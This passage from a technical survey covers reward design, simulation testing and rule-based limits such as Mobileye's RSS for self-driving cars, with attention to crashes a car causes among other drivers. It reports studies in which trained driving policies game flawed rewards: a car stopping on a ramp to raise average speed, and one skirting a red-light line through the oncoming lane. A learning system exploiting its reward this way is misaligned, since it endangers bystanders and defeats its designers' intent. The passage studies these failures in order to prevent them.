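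Designers correct only the problems they notice, and they are more likely to notice a car going round in circles than one that makes the driver behind it brake hard, especially if nobody measures the braking. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveyed about 100 papers that used the CARLA simulator. The most common performance measures included success rate, collision rate, average speed and distance from the lane centre. None of the common ones recorded what happened to the surrounding traffic.

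### Making the checks less dependent on people

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* found no established way to validate driving rewards beyond the eight manual checks. It describes these checks as hard to apply to something as complex as driving and calls for an automatic method.

Researchers have since automated parts of the work. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) represents the reward as a machine that moves between a few states, and uses software to search for any sequence of events that breaks a stated rule. One rule is that no reward should increase once the situation has become unsafe. The software returns any violating sequence as a counterexample, so designers can correct the reward before training. But "unsafe" here means the car is too close to an obstacle. The software would find no violation in a swerve that kept the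 car clear of everything, even if a neighbouring car crashed.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a way to measure how closely a reward function's rankings of drives match a person's. The measurement can be misleading if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they really believe. For example, someone who sees only the view from inside the car might well rank the swerve first.

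Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, try to prevent flaws in the reward function instead of finding them afterwards. The designer lists what the task involves and asks why each item matters until only basic goals are left. For instance, "avoid traffic" becomes "minimize time". The designer then picks something measurable to stand for each goal. To set the weights, a person chooses between pairs of invented drives, and each choice rules out a large share of the remaining possible weights.

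The method is more orderly than trial and error, but it can still leave out harm to other people. In one of Shi and Knox's examples, "minimize collisions" is measured by peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes). If the sensors are on the car, they will detect a blow to that car but not the neighbouring car hitting the barrier. The questions about pairs of drives wouldn't reveal this omission, because they describe each drive only by the quantities already chosen.

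### Adding terms for other drivers

A designer can look for missing attributes by going through the outcomes that matter and asking which reward term would change if each one happened. Going through the people affected, including those outside the car, also helps.

Published reward functions rarely account for the car's effect on other drivers. In the papers that Delavari and colleagues surveyed, the most frequent terms concerned collisions, speed and distance from the lane centre. A few papers had less common terms, such as a penalty when a pedestrian comes within a set distance of the car, but no category in the survey covers crashes among other road users. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained policies with a simple reward and a complex one. The simple reward covers collisions, leaving the road and reaching the goal. The complex one adds terms for comfort, lane position, speed, reversing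 and time, but neither has a term for the effect on other drivers.

Two studies of merging show that such terms are possible. *Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios* (Hu, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) describes a reward function that took 5 points from a car for making another brake hard, and 5 or 10 points for a collision, depending on who had priority. The cars also shared a penalty of 1 point for every sudden brake within 50 metres of the merge. In 100 simulated tests, cars trained this way always merged without a collision, and in 95 of the tests no car lost any points. With an earlier version, trained only to follow the rules of priority, no car lost any points in 64 of the tests. Its merging cars were too cautious. They always gave way to the main road and held up the drivers behind them.

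Arbabi, Tavernini and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Merge Scenarios via Learning-based Prediction*, penalised two effects on the main road. The car lost 5 points if another driver had to slow by 4 metres per second squared or more. It lost 10 if it left too little time to the car behind, which meant either of two things:

- The car behind would reach it in under 3.3 seconds if both kept their speeds.
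- The car behind would take under 1.3 seconds to cover the gap between them.

If a car merges at 15 metres per second, 30 metres ahead of one travelling at 25, the follower closes the gap at 10 metres per second and would reach the merging car in 3 seconds. The follower also covers 30 metres in 1.2 seconds, so the merge breaks both limits.

Arbabi and colleagues added the second penalty, for short gaps, because their planner predicted other drivers with a model trained on data that contained no collisions. The model performed poorly when a collision was close, so the planner rated some dangerous merges as reasonable. The penalty kept the car out of situations where its predictions were unreliable. This is also useful for non-contact crashes, which planners may fail to predict too.

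A new term also needs the right weight, and an indifference calculation can test it. In this study a completed merge earned 5 points, each decision to wait cost 0.3, and points counted for a tenth less with every decision that passed. If the car merges at once and makes somebody brake hard, it scores 5 − 5 = 0, provided that the gap is long enough. If it waits for *n* decisions and then merges without trouble, it scores

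5 × 0.9ⁿ − 3 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

where the second part is the sum of the waiting penalties. This falls to about zero when *n* is nine. Many of the planner's decisions last one second, so by this rough calculation, making a driver brake hard becomes the better option once the alternative is a wait of ten seconds or so. The designers may consider that acceptable, but they should know that they have chosen it.

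### What the added terms still miss

Hard braking and short gaps are warning signs of a crash, but they don't cover every way a car can cause one. Another driver might steer into a barrier without braking first, or brake gently and be hit by an inattentive driver behind. A self-driving car could stay just within every limit and still contribute to both kinds of crash.

Designers could instead penalise non-contact crashes, but they must then decide which ones the car is responsible for. If every nearby crash counts, the car loses points for accidents it had nothing to do with, and may learn to avoid busy roads. One solution is to replay the simulated scene with the car braking instead of swerving, and to count the crash only if it doesn't happen in the replay.

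Designers also have to decide how heavily to penalize a crash the car causes between others compared with one of its own. If the car loses a million points for its own collision and a thousand for a crash it causes between others, it gains by causing fewer than a thousand of those crashes to avoid one collision. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that all the terms share a unit. The US Department of Transportation put the value of a statistical life, a figure for pricing small changes in the risk of death, at $11.6 million in 2020. That figure is the same whichever car the person was in. Knox and colleagues also suggest splitting the usual collision penalty into harm to people and animals, damage to other property, and repairs to the car. They propose this to avoid counting repairs twice, but it also allows harm to people to count whether or not the car touched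 them.

Even a well-chosen penalty has no effect in training if the crash it penalizes can't happen in the simulator. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, every vehicle followed a fixed path. In the study by Arbabi and colleagues, drivers on the main road responded to the merging car by speeding up or slowing down. None of those simulated drivers could have swerved into a barrier.

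## Watching what trained driving systems do in simulation

On paper, engineers can compare only the drives somebody thought to write down, while training tries millions. They therefore also need to run the trained policy in a simulator and watch what it does to its own car and to everyone nearby. Researchers have caught policies using harmful strategies this way, but the best-known case involved a goal other than avoiding collisions, and most later studies recorded only the car's own crashes.

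### The car that stopped so that traffic could speed up

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained policies in a traffic simulator called Flow. Its simulated drivers behave roughly as people do, trying to travel fast but slowing down when they get too close to the vehicle ahead. In one test, cars from a ramp had to merge onto a busy highway. The policy controlled only the acceleration of a car on the ramp. It observed the position and speed of that car and of the cars directly in front of and behind it.

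The true reward favoured short journey times and gentle acceleration. The researchers created a proxy reward by replacing journey time with the vehicles' average speed, which seems like a similar measure. They then trained neural networks of different sizes on the proxy reward.

With a small network, the car merged and slightly slowed the traffic on the highway, but with a larger one it stopped on the ramp and stayed there. Stopping scored better because the proxy reward was the average speed of all the cars. Suppose, for example, that there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges and all 21 travel at 20 metres per second, the average is 20. If it stays put and the others travel at 22, the average rises to 440 ÷ 21, or about 21, even though the passengers in the stopped car never reach their destination.

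At a certain network size, the proxy reward rose sharply while the true reward fell sharply. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition*. Engineers who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen the car merge normally.

This policy's objective was speed, not collision avoidance, and its behavior left the car's own passengers worse off and other drivers better off. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a car will protect itself at other people's expense, but it does show that a policy can learn a harmful strategy that uses only the accelerator and brake, and that a more capable policy may learn one that a weaker policy did not.

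### Nine flawed rewards

The merging car was one of nine cases. Pan and colleagues also wrote flawed rewards for a simulated response to COVID-19, for the Atari video game Riverraid, and for giving insulin to a patient with diabetes. They sorted the flaws into three kinds:

- A *weighting* error includes the right things but gets their relative importance wrong.
- A *concept* error measures the wrong thing, such as speed instead of journey time.
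- A *scope* error measures over too small an area or time. A city that monitors speeds only on its highways, for example, may push congestion onto local streets.

| Setting | Flaw in the proxy | Kind | Did larger networks do worse on the true reward? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Weighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Weighting | Yes | Yes |
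| Traffic | Speed replaces journey time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Health cost weighted too low | Weighting | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Video game | Smooth movement weighted too low | Weighting | No | No |
| Video game | Penalty for shooting added | Concept | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost | Concept | Yes | No |

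All three errors can hide harm to other drivers. A reward might include too small a penalty for their crashes, attribute a crash to the car only if the car made contact, or leave out crashes that happen more than a second after the car has driven past.

Four of the nine proxies did not lower the true reward as the networks grew. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks shot less but survived much longer, so they scored more points. A flawed reward can still lead to good behaviour. However, one of the four proxies did lower the true reward when the researchers trained the policy for longer instead of enlarging the network.

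The count of five harmful proxies also depends on what the researchers chose as the true reward. In the insulin case, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but their treatment cost more. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they assume the patient needs the cheapest treatment, though a richer patient might well prefer the larger networks' treatment.

In most of the cases checked, the proxy and the true reward tended to rise and fall together, even when optimising the proxy did harm. A tester therefore can't conclude that a reward is safe just because it usually agrees with what people want. The exception was the merging car, where the two were negatively correlated, so a tester who compared them would have had a warning.

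### What happens when only safety earns reward

*Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing a collision goal. It describes a planner that uses camera images to choose among thousands of possible four-second paths. During training, a set of rules scored every path in every scene, so the planner didn't need a human driver to copy. The researchers varied which rules counted towards the reward. The scores below are out of 100, and higher is better.

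| What the reward covered | Avoiding at-fault collisions | Progress | Smoothness from one plan to the next | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 98.6 | 63.3 | 24.5 | 72.0 |
| Safety and progress | 98.4 | 83.8 | 49.8 | 82.4 |
| Safety, progress and comfort | 97.8 | 84.1 | 77.2 | 85.3 |

The safety reward covered avoiding collisions, staying on the road, driving in the right direction, obeying traffic lights and keeping to the lane. When trained on this reward alone, the car had slightly fewer at-fault collisions but made much less progress, which is a mild form of staying parked to avoid collisions. The test lasted four seconds, and a car that is already moving will cover some ground in that time whatever it does, so the fall in progress might have been larger in a longer test.

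Compared with the safety-only reward, the full reward lowered the collision score by less than one point and raised the progress score by more than 20. But the collision score counts only crashes for which the planner's own car is at fault, so it wouldn't change if a slow or jerky car made the drivers behind it run into one another. The experiment shows that a safety-only reward produces hesitant driving, but not whether the hesitation endangers anyone. In one scene, the planner trained on the full reward gave a cyclist more room than the human driver had.

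Developers can also reward the paths that people prefer. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, started from a score that compares a planned path with up to three human-rated alternatives. They found two loopholes in that score and changed their training reward to close them.

One loophole was that the score used the car's position only at three and five seconds ahead. At 20 metres per second, a car covers 40 metres between those points, so it could drift towards the next lane and back without losing points. Lu and colleagues added checks at one, two and four seconds. The other was that the score used only the best match among the rated paths, so a policy could learn to copy whichever highly rated path was easiest to match. The new reward combined all the matches, with weights that depend only on the raters' opinions, so the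 policy can't influence the weights.

On 100 driving sequences held back from training, the original reward led to a best score of 7.99. Adding the extra checks alone gave 7.97, changing the weights alone gave 8.15, and a tuned combination gave 8.21. The new weights seem to account for most of the gain. But the researchers tested every version with the original score, which ignores the car's position between the checks, so the results couldn't show whether the extra checks had stopped any drifting. Neither the extra checks nor the new weights measure how other drivers respond to the car's path.

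### Practising against copies of itself

In *self-play*, a single policy controls many or all of the cars in a simulation and learns from the experience of each one. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025) ran the largest demonstration of self-play in driving. They trained a policy over 1.6 billion kilometres in a simulator called GIGAFLOW, using a simple reward and no human driving data. They report that the policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents.

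In these systems, each car normally collects its own reward. In the newer simulator of this type that *Pictura* (2026) describes, each car maximises its own total reward, with penalties for collisions, leaving the road and running red lights. Suppose car A cuts in front of car B, and B swerves to avoid it and hits car C. B and C lose points, but A doesn't. The policy learns from A's experience that cutting in is rewarded, and from B's how to dodge better. Self-play can therefore train cars to impose on others and to tolerate it when others do the same, and few crashes will reveal this behaviour.

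*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) follows the GIGAFLOW recipe and describes the reward in detail. Reaching the destination earns one point. The collision penalty is a coefficient of up to 3 plus a tenth of the car's speed in metres per second, so a car that crashes at 10 metres per second can lose 4 points. Smaller terms cover progress, comfort and lane position, and there are penalties for leaving the road and running red lights. No term covers a crash between two other cars. During training, the researchers gave each car different coefficients, so that careful and careless drivers shared the road. They used the careful setting for the tests.

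This reward is lenient by the check on paper. If we ignore its smaller terms, setting out earns more reward than staying parked unless more than about one trip in five ends in such a crash. Yet the trained policy drove cautiously. After training it to work from camera images, the researchers compared it with a similar system that had learned by copying human drivers. In a simulator built from recordings of real streets, its average speed in collisions was 1.95 metres per second, against 5.27 for the system that copied humans. A weak penalty can be enough when the car loses little by avoiding a crash, so a reward that fails the check on paper doesn't always produce a reckless car.

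In the hardest tests, where other cars drove aggressively at the tested car, the imitator scored 32.5 and the self-play car 21.6. The imitator did better because it tended to drive fast and so outran the other cars. The self-play car gave way and often got stuck, which is some evidence against the fear that a goal of avoiding collisions makes cars force other people out of their way. But the benchmark scored only the tested car's own collisions, progress and comfort, so a crash between other cars would not have lowered its score.

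Another attempt to reproduce GIGAFLOW did produce a strategy that endangers other people. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained a policy on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope eventually to use it on a real car. Their simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, and penalised cars for crossing it. The policy learned to enter the junction without a penalty by driving around the line in the oncoming lane.

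The researchers watched 110 red-light violations and estimated that about 16% were of this kind. Most of the rest came from a difference between the rules in training and in the test. The car was avoiding a penalty unrelated to collisions, but the way it did so put it in the path of oncoming traffic. Sisask and colleagues suggest an extra penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red, whichever lane the car uses. They also note that GIGAFLOW's policy ran very few red lights, although as far as they know its rewards for traffic lights were very similar. So a policy won't necessarily learn to exploit a loophole in its reward.

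Their training data also shows how much one driver's safety depends on another's priorities. As in the work by Rowe and colleagues, each car had its own collision coefficient, here between 0 and 1. In 49% of collisions, at least one car had a coefficient below 0.1, though only about 19% of all pairs would include such a car if coefficients were spread evenly. The other car's coefficient made little difference, so even a car that gave a lot of weight to avoiding collisions couldn't do much to protect itself from one that gave it little.

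### When other drivers always make way

Many simulators control the surrounding traffic with the Intelligent Driver Model, the same formula that Flow uses. It sets a driver's acceleration as

*a* × [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)^δ − (*s*\*/*s*)²]

where *v* is the driver's speed, *v*₀ the speed they would like, *s* the gap to the vehicle ahead and *s*\* the gap they want. The constant *a* is their strongest acceleration, and δ controls how it tapers off as they approach their preferred speed.

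Suppose *a* is 1 metre per second squared and a driver is travelling at the preferred speed, so the first two terms in the brackets cancel. If the driver wants a gap of 20 metres and another car cuts in 10 metres ahead, the last term becomes (20/10)² = 4. The driver then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, which Arbabi and colleagues treated as hard enough to penalise. This simulated driver always reacts at once. The cut-in can't make them swerve into a barrier, because they always keep to the centre of the lane.

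*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* warns that policies trained in such traffic can exploit its regularities, and reports a related problem in self-play, based on policies trained for 100 billion steps of simulated driving. A policy trained with a simple reward caused almost no collisions when it drove among copies of itself. In traffic that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, its at-fault collision rate was about ten times higher and didn't steadily fall with more training. The gap was even wider with a more detailed reward.

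The policy caused the most collisions among cars that replayed recorded journeys and couldn't react to it. This suggests that it had been relying on other cars to get out of the way. The result isn't conclusive, because a replayed car will also drive into a vehicle that is driving safely but has left the path of the original recording. But real drivers sometimes fail to react too, and a safe lane change has to allow for that.

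Sisask and colleagues found more direct signs of the same dependence. They reviewed 56 failures in which other cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model. In 11%, the policy had moved into another car's lane and that car had then hit it from the side or from behind. They also built 63 scenes in which one car approached a junction or roundabout on the main road and another came from a side road with a give-way line. When the policy drove both cars, there were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of scenes. Hiding the line from the policy changed what happened in only one scene.

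The convention works as long as everyone follows it, but a person on the main road would expect the other car to wait and might not brake in time. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that self-play can produce "effective but alien driving conventions" that don't work with people. *SPACeR* (2025) raises the same concern and adds a reward for driving like a model trained on human behaviour.

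None of these measurements counts cut-ins that don't end in a crash. If the car forces its way into a gap and the driver behind brakes just in time, the simulator records the drive as incident-free. Testers could find such cases by rerunning the scene with the driver behind reacting a second late, or not at all, and counting how many lane changes end in a crash.

They would also need a suitable rule for blame. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, a stationary car is never at fault. If another vehicle hits the car from behind, the car is at fault only if it is changing lanes at that moment. A car could cut in, straighten up, brake hard and be hit from behind without being judged at fault. The rules cover only collisions involving the tested car, so a crash between two of its neighbours would not appear in the results.

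Training against more varied traffic should help. While training their first policy, Rowe and colleagues made 10% of the cars replay recordings, so the policy regularly met drivers who wouldn't make way for it. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* credits GIGAFLOW's mixture of driving styles with narrowing the gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar traffic. In a benchmark run with the Intelligent Driver Model, GIGAFLOW's policy collided in 0.43% of scenes, against 2.2% for the better of the two policies from Tartu. Excessive caution doesn't solve the problem, though. When *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* compared three driving styles, the cautious one collided slightly more often than the normal one, apparently because hesitating in dense traffic led to dangerous situations.

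### Letting software search for failures

Engineers can't watch millions of simulated drives, and random traffic seldom produces the unlucky timing that leads to a crash, so they can have software search for that timing. In *adaptive stress testing*, which researchers first developed for systems that prevent aircraft collisions, a second program controls the surroundings and searches for conditions that make the system fail. For a self-driving car, the program might control how a pedestrian walks and what errors the sensors make, while the car's policy stays fixed.

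The search would be useless if it could have pedestrians leap in front of the car at random. It therefore looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. If *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the disturbances at each step, it tries to maximise

log *p*(*x*₁) + log *p*(*x*₂) + ...

subject to the condition that the drive ends in failure. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose one crash requires a driver to react late, with a probability of 0.1, and then to steer too sharply, with a probability of 0.05. Their product is 0.005. Another crash requires three events with a probability of 0.01 each, for a product of 0.000001. The search prefers the first.

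Testers usually define a failure as a collision involving the tested car, so the standard search finds ways the world can hurt the car. To find ways the car can hurt others, they have to change that definition. Counting every crash in the scene would include crashes the tested car did nothing to cause, because the search also influences the other drivers, and the easiest way to produce a crash would be to make two of them hit each other.

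Testers can rule out such crashes by replaying each one with the same disturbances but with the car braking in its lane, and discarding any that still happen. As in training, the simulated drivers must also be able to swerve into barriers. Near misses between other vehicles can guide the search towards crashes, because a result of only "crash" or "no crash" doesn't show how close a test came to causing one.

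These searches tend to find crashes that no driver could have avoided, and often the same type repeatedly. Later versions reward the search for finding new kinds of failure and failures in which the car behaved improperly. The definition of "improperly" matters because a crude rule for assigning blame would make the search discard cases in which the car cuts in and brakes.

A search that finds a failure also shows only that the failure is possible. Any estimate of how likely it is depends on the probabilities the testers supplied. A search that finds nothing may have missed the situations in which the system fails.

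Another kind of automated test looks for suspicious policies instead of dangerous scenes. Pan and colleagues compared a new policy's choices with those of a smaller policy they trusted, in the same situations, and flagged large differences. They measured how often this method ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. For the car that stopped on the ramp, their three main detectors scored 53%, 55% and 71%. On a different traffic problem they scored 74% to 89%, but each detector fell below 60% on at least one task. Large differences are therefore worth investigating, but small ones are little evidence that a policy is safe.

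### Whether simulated people react like real ones

Mobileye's general objection to testing in simulation, raised in the 2017 paper that introduced RSS, is that a simulator can be accurate for one driving policy and inaccurate for another. Suppose engineers show that a policy crashes about as often in their simulator as on the road, and conclude that the simulator is accurate. They then train a new policy that very occasionally does something strange, which confuses human drivers and leads to a crash. The old policy never did this, so nobody has checked how the simulated drivers respond to it, and the simulator may show no crash.

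The objection is especially serious for non-contact crashes, which depend entirely on how other people react. It also applies most strongly to the strategies that testers are looking for, because human drivers and earlier policies seldom used them.

Simulated drivers that are more realistic in general may still respond unrealistically to unusual manoeuvres. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* scored several driver models on how closely they matched recorded traffic. In scenes with many interactions, real recordings scored 0.80, the best learned model 0.74 and the Intelligent Driver Model 0.67. But the recordings contain few cars that swerve across lanes or back up at a junction to make somebody else go first, so a high score doesn't show that a model responds to those manoeuvres as people would.

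Engineers should use simulation to find dangerous manoeuvres, without expecting it to prove that a policy is safe. They can test each suspicious manoeuvre against several models of other drivers. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* offers eight kinds of traffic, including aggressive, cautious and mixed. If a lane change is safe only when the driver in the next lane is cautious, engineers should treat it as unsafe, whichever model turns out to be the most realistic.

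The engineers can then measure how people respond to that manoeuvre. For a sudden swerve, they could do this safely with a driving-simulator study like the one by Broaddus and colleagues. They would add the results to their driver models and repeat the process each time retraining changed the car's behaviour. This answers Mobileye's objection only for manoeuvres that the testers have noticed. They could still miss one that looks harmless in every model because none of the simulated drivers can panic.

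## Forbidding manoeuvres that endanger others

When engineers find a manoeuvre that endangers other people, they can add a penalty for it to the car's score, but then they have to get the penalty's weight right. Or they can write a rule that forbids the manoeuvre. The planner then discards every path that breaks a rule and picks the best-scoring path from the rest. If the swerve around the plank breaks a rule, the planner rejects it no matter how well it would have scored.

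Forbidding manoeuvres that endanger others limits what the car may do to avoid collisions but doesn't change its objective. The ban can protect the driver in the next lane even if the objective ignores that driver, and it applies however many collisions a forbidden manoeuvre would avoid. However, engineers must define "endangering others" exactly enough for software to check it many times a second, and an optimising planner may still choose dangerous manoeuvres that the definition doesn't cover.

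### The rules of RSS

The clearest attempt at such a definition is RSS, Mobileye's set of rules. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) started from the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They wanted rules with provable consequences because they doubted that test driving could establish safety. By their figures, human driving leads to about one death per million hours. Showing that a car is a thousand times safer would take about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles, and testers would have to start again whenever the planning software changed.

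RSS expresses five common-sense driving rules mathematically. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way, and it must take care where visibility is limited. The last rule requires a car to avoid an accident whenever it can do so "without causing another one".

The mathematics begins with the distance a car must keep from the one ahead. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car keeps accelerating until it responds, and then brakes only as hard as the rules oblige it to. The safe distance is just long enough for both cars to stop without touching:

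*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*)

Here *v* is the rear car's speed, *u* the front car's speed and *ρ* the response time. The rear car accelerates at up to *a* during the response time and then brakes at *b* or more. The front car brakes at no more than *B*. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The response time is 0.5 seconds, *a* is 3 metres per second squared, *b* is 4 and *B* is 8. The rear car covers 15.4 metres and reaches 31.5 metres per second before it responds, then needs another 124 metres to stop. The front car stops in 56.3 metres, so the safe distance is 15.4 + 124 − 56.3, or about 83 metres.

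The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 83 m |
| The rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more, not 4 | 42 m |
| The front car might brake at 10 m/s², not 8 | 94 m |
| The rear car takes 1 second to respond, not 0.5 | 111 m |
| The front car might stop instantly | 139 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values. Traffic can't flow normally if the rules assume that the car ahead might stop instantly, but the proof doesn't cover cars that can brake harder than the rules assume.

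### From danger to a duty to evade

Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthways and sideways. RSS therefore defines a safe sideways distance as well as a lengthways one, and calls a situation *dangerous* when neither distance is safe. Cars driving side by side are always too close lengthways, so only the sideways gap keeps them out of danger. Cars in the same lane rely on the lengthways gap.

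A car's *proper response* depends on which of the two distances became unsafe last. A car that has been closing on another in its lane must brake. Two cars that have been drifting together from neighbouring lanes must each stop moving sideways. These duties begin after a short response time.

RSS assigns blame based on when the danger began, which works better than always blaming the following driver. Suppose a car cuts in 20 metres ahead of another at motorway speed, straightens up, brakes and gets hit from behind. The lengthways distance was unsafe before the cut-in, and the sideways distance became unsafe during it. Under RSS, the car cutting in is responsible because it should have stopped moving sideways, whereas the fault rule in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* would have cleared it.

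Sometimes the other driver doesn't respond properly. A car in the next lane might keep drifting across until it is about to hit the self-driving car. The self-driving car then looks for an evasive manoeuvre, such as braking or moving away. It predicts that the drifting car will keep its present acceleration or, if it is slowing down, keep slowing until it stops. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this a *naive prediction*. Under that prediction, the manoeuvre must avoid a collision with the drifting car and end with the two cars out of danger.

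An evasive manoeuvre is *legal* only if it satisfies the car's proper response towards everyone else on the road and stays within set limits on acceleration, braking and sideways acceleration. The car must make a legal evasive manoeuvre if one exists. It may not escape a collision by violating its proper response towards a third driver, even if it will otherwise be hit.

In the invented table of manoeuvres given earlier, swerving had the fewest collisions for the car itself. RSS would still forbid the swerve if it took the car dangerously close to another road user.

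### Why the proof survives

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if every car on a multi-lane road responds properly, no cars collide. In their proof, any two cars that start out of danger can't collide without first entering a dangerous situation. When they enter one, both respond properly, and the safe distances leave them enough room to stop approaching each other before they touch. Either the danger passes, and the same argument applies to the next dangerous situation, or the cars never come close enough to collide.

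With more than two cars, each car works out the limits it must observe toward every other car and obeys the strictest. These limits never conflict on parallel lanes, but they can where routes cross or merge, so RSS has further definitions for junctions, based on who has priority.

The duty to evade doesn't invalidate the proof, because a legal evasive manoeuvre obeys the same limits that the proof relies on. If everybody responds properly, no car ever needs to evade. If one driver breaks the rules, the proof no longer covers that driver's car, but the argument about pairs still covers the evading car and any third car, as long as both keep responding properly.

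### How a permitted manoeuvre can still cause a crash

The proof covers contact between cars that follow the rules. A non-contact crash can happen when a person reacts badly to a manoeuvre the rules permit.

A self-driving car travelling at 30 metres per second might change lanes to escape a drifting lorry, moving in front of a driver travelling at 20 metres per second. With the same values as before, the safe distance is only about 12 metres, because the self-driving car is faster and would take longer to stop. The car is therefore allowed to pull in 12 metres ahead of the other driver. A startled person might steer into the barrier, or brake so hard that a van behind runs into them. The self-driving car has kept to its limits in both cases. Under RSS, any fault for the collision with the van would lie with the driver who braked or the van's driver, and the crash into the barrier involves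 no other car.

More realistic values would help. If the rules gave the human driver one second to respond instead of half a second, the safe distance would rise to about 31 metres. But a longer distance would still protect only against the reactions the formula describes, braking late and braking gently, and not against a driver who panics and swerves.

The sideways rule can allow even closer encounters. Suppose that cars accelerate sideways at up to 1 metre per second squared, brake sideways at 2 or more, respond in half a second and must end up at least 10 centimetres apart. Each car could drift about 19 centimetres before its sideways motion stopped, so two cars driving straight ahead would be at a safe distance under the rule with 48 centimetres between them. These values are invented, but any values that allow normal traffic in narrow lanes will let cars pass close enough to frighten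 somebody.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered letting a car change lanes only if everybody else could carry on undisturbed, but rejected this rule because it would make the car too cautious and block traffic. With the values in the worked example, a car may move into a lane as long as the driver behind could avoid a crash by braking at 4 metres per second squared, even if the car in front then braked as hard as allowed. Arbabi and colleagues treated braking that hard as something to penalise. So RSS permits some of the pressure on other drivers that a well-designed reward function would discourage.

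The naive prediction is another weak point. Suppose an oncoming driver falls asleep and drifts into the self-driving car's lane. The self-driving car predicts that the drift will continue and moves towards the side the other car seems to be leaving. If the driver wakes and swerves back to that side, the two cars can collide head-on. The self-driving car can update its prediction many times a second, so it has a chance to correct the manoeuvre, but at high speed it may not have room.

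Engineers can reduce these risks by treating RSS as a minimum and choosing among the permitted manoeuvres with a score that counts other people's hard braking and non-contact crashes. They can also require larger minimum distances for evasive manoeuvres than for ordinary driving, because other people have less warning. Neither step invalidates the proof as long as the car still meets every RSS limit.

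RSS has influenced research and standards. Naumann and colleagues built a planner around it, and Abouelazm and colleagues turned its distances into penalties in a reward function, although a penalty doesn't give the guarantee that a strict rule does. IEEE 2846, an engineering standard from 2022, lists the kinds of assumption that a safety model should make about other road users, such as how hard the car ahead might brake, but doesn't set values for them.

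### Keeping bystanders out of it

Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) uses an interview to present a related approach that Chris Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford University, worked on with colleagues at Ford. It also begins with the duty of care, but defines that duty using traffic law, court decisions and jury instructions. A car should obey traffic law unless it has to break it to avoid a collision, and even then it must keep its duty to everyone else. If a cyclist moves into its path, the car may cross a double yellow line if there is no oncoming traffic, but it may not swerve into another car whose driver was obeying the law.

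A person who runs a red light has breached their duty to the self-driving car, but the car still owes them a duty of care. Gerdes would have the car do everything physically possible to avoid hitting them "without dragging anybody else into it", so that the conflict stays between the car and the person who created it.

His moral reason is that people who follow the rules expect to travel safely, and it is hard to justify harming someone who had no part in the emergency. His practical reason is that the car can't predict the injuries from each possible impact well enough to choose between victims. Gerdes adds that a manufacturer whose car deliberately killed one person to save five would probably face significant liability.

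Gerdes also criticises RSS for not explicitly specifying what a car should do when a collision is unavoidable. The car will do something, whether its designers chose that behaviour or it emerged from their rules. His principle fills part of this gap by ruling out a swerve into a bystander. In the plank example, perhaps nobody on the road created the conflict. The ban on involving others still applies, so the car should brake in its lane and may hit the plank, leaving its own passengers with most of the risk.

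The principle is hardest to defend when the harms are very unequal. Suppose a child runs into the road and the car could avoid the child by scraping a neighbouring car at low relative speed. A scrape between two cars travelling in the same direction will usually be much less serious than a car striking a child, so a rule that never allows the scrape would be too strict. Gerdes asks why anyone should presume that the harm to the neighbour would be smaller, which is a good objection when the outcome is uncertain. Goodall's objective, which weighs severity by probability, could allow the scrape, and German law puts human life above property when harm is unavoidable.

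Even so, the principle has an advantage for non-contact crashes, because the car owes the neighbour a duty of care that goes beyond avoiding contact. A sudden cut-in that predictably makes the neighbour crash would break that duty even if the car kept a gap of 12 metres. But judging what is predictable requires a forecast of how people react, and an engineer would still have to turn the duty into distances and speeds. Gerdes says the resulting rules start to look a little like RSS.

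### Whether avoiding fault is enough

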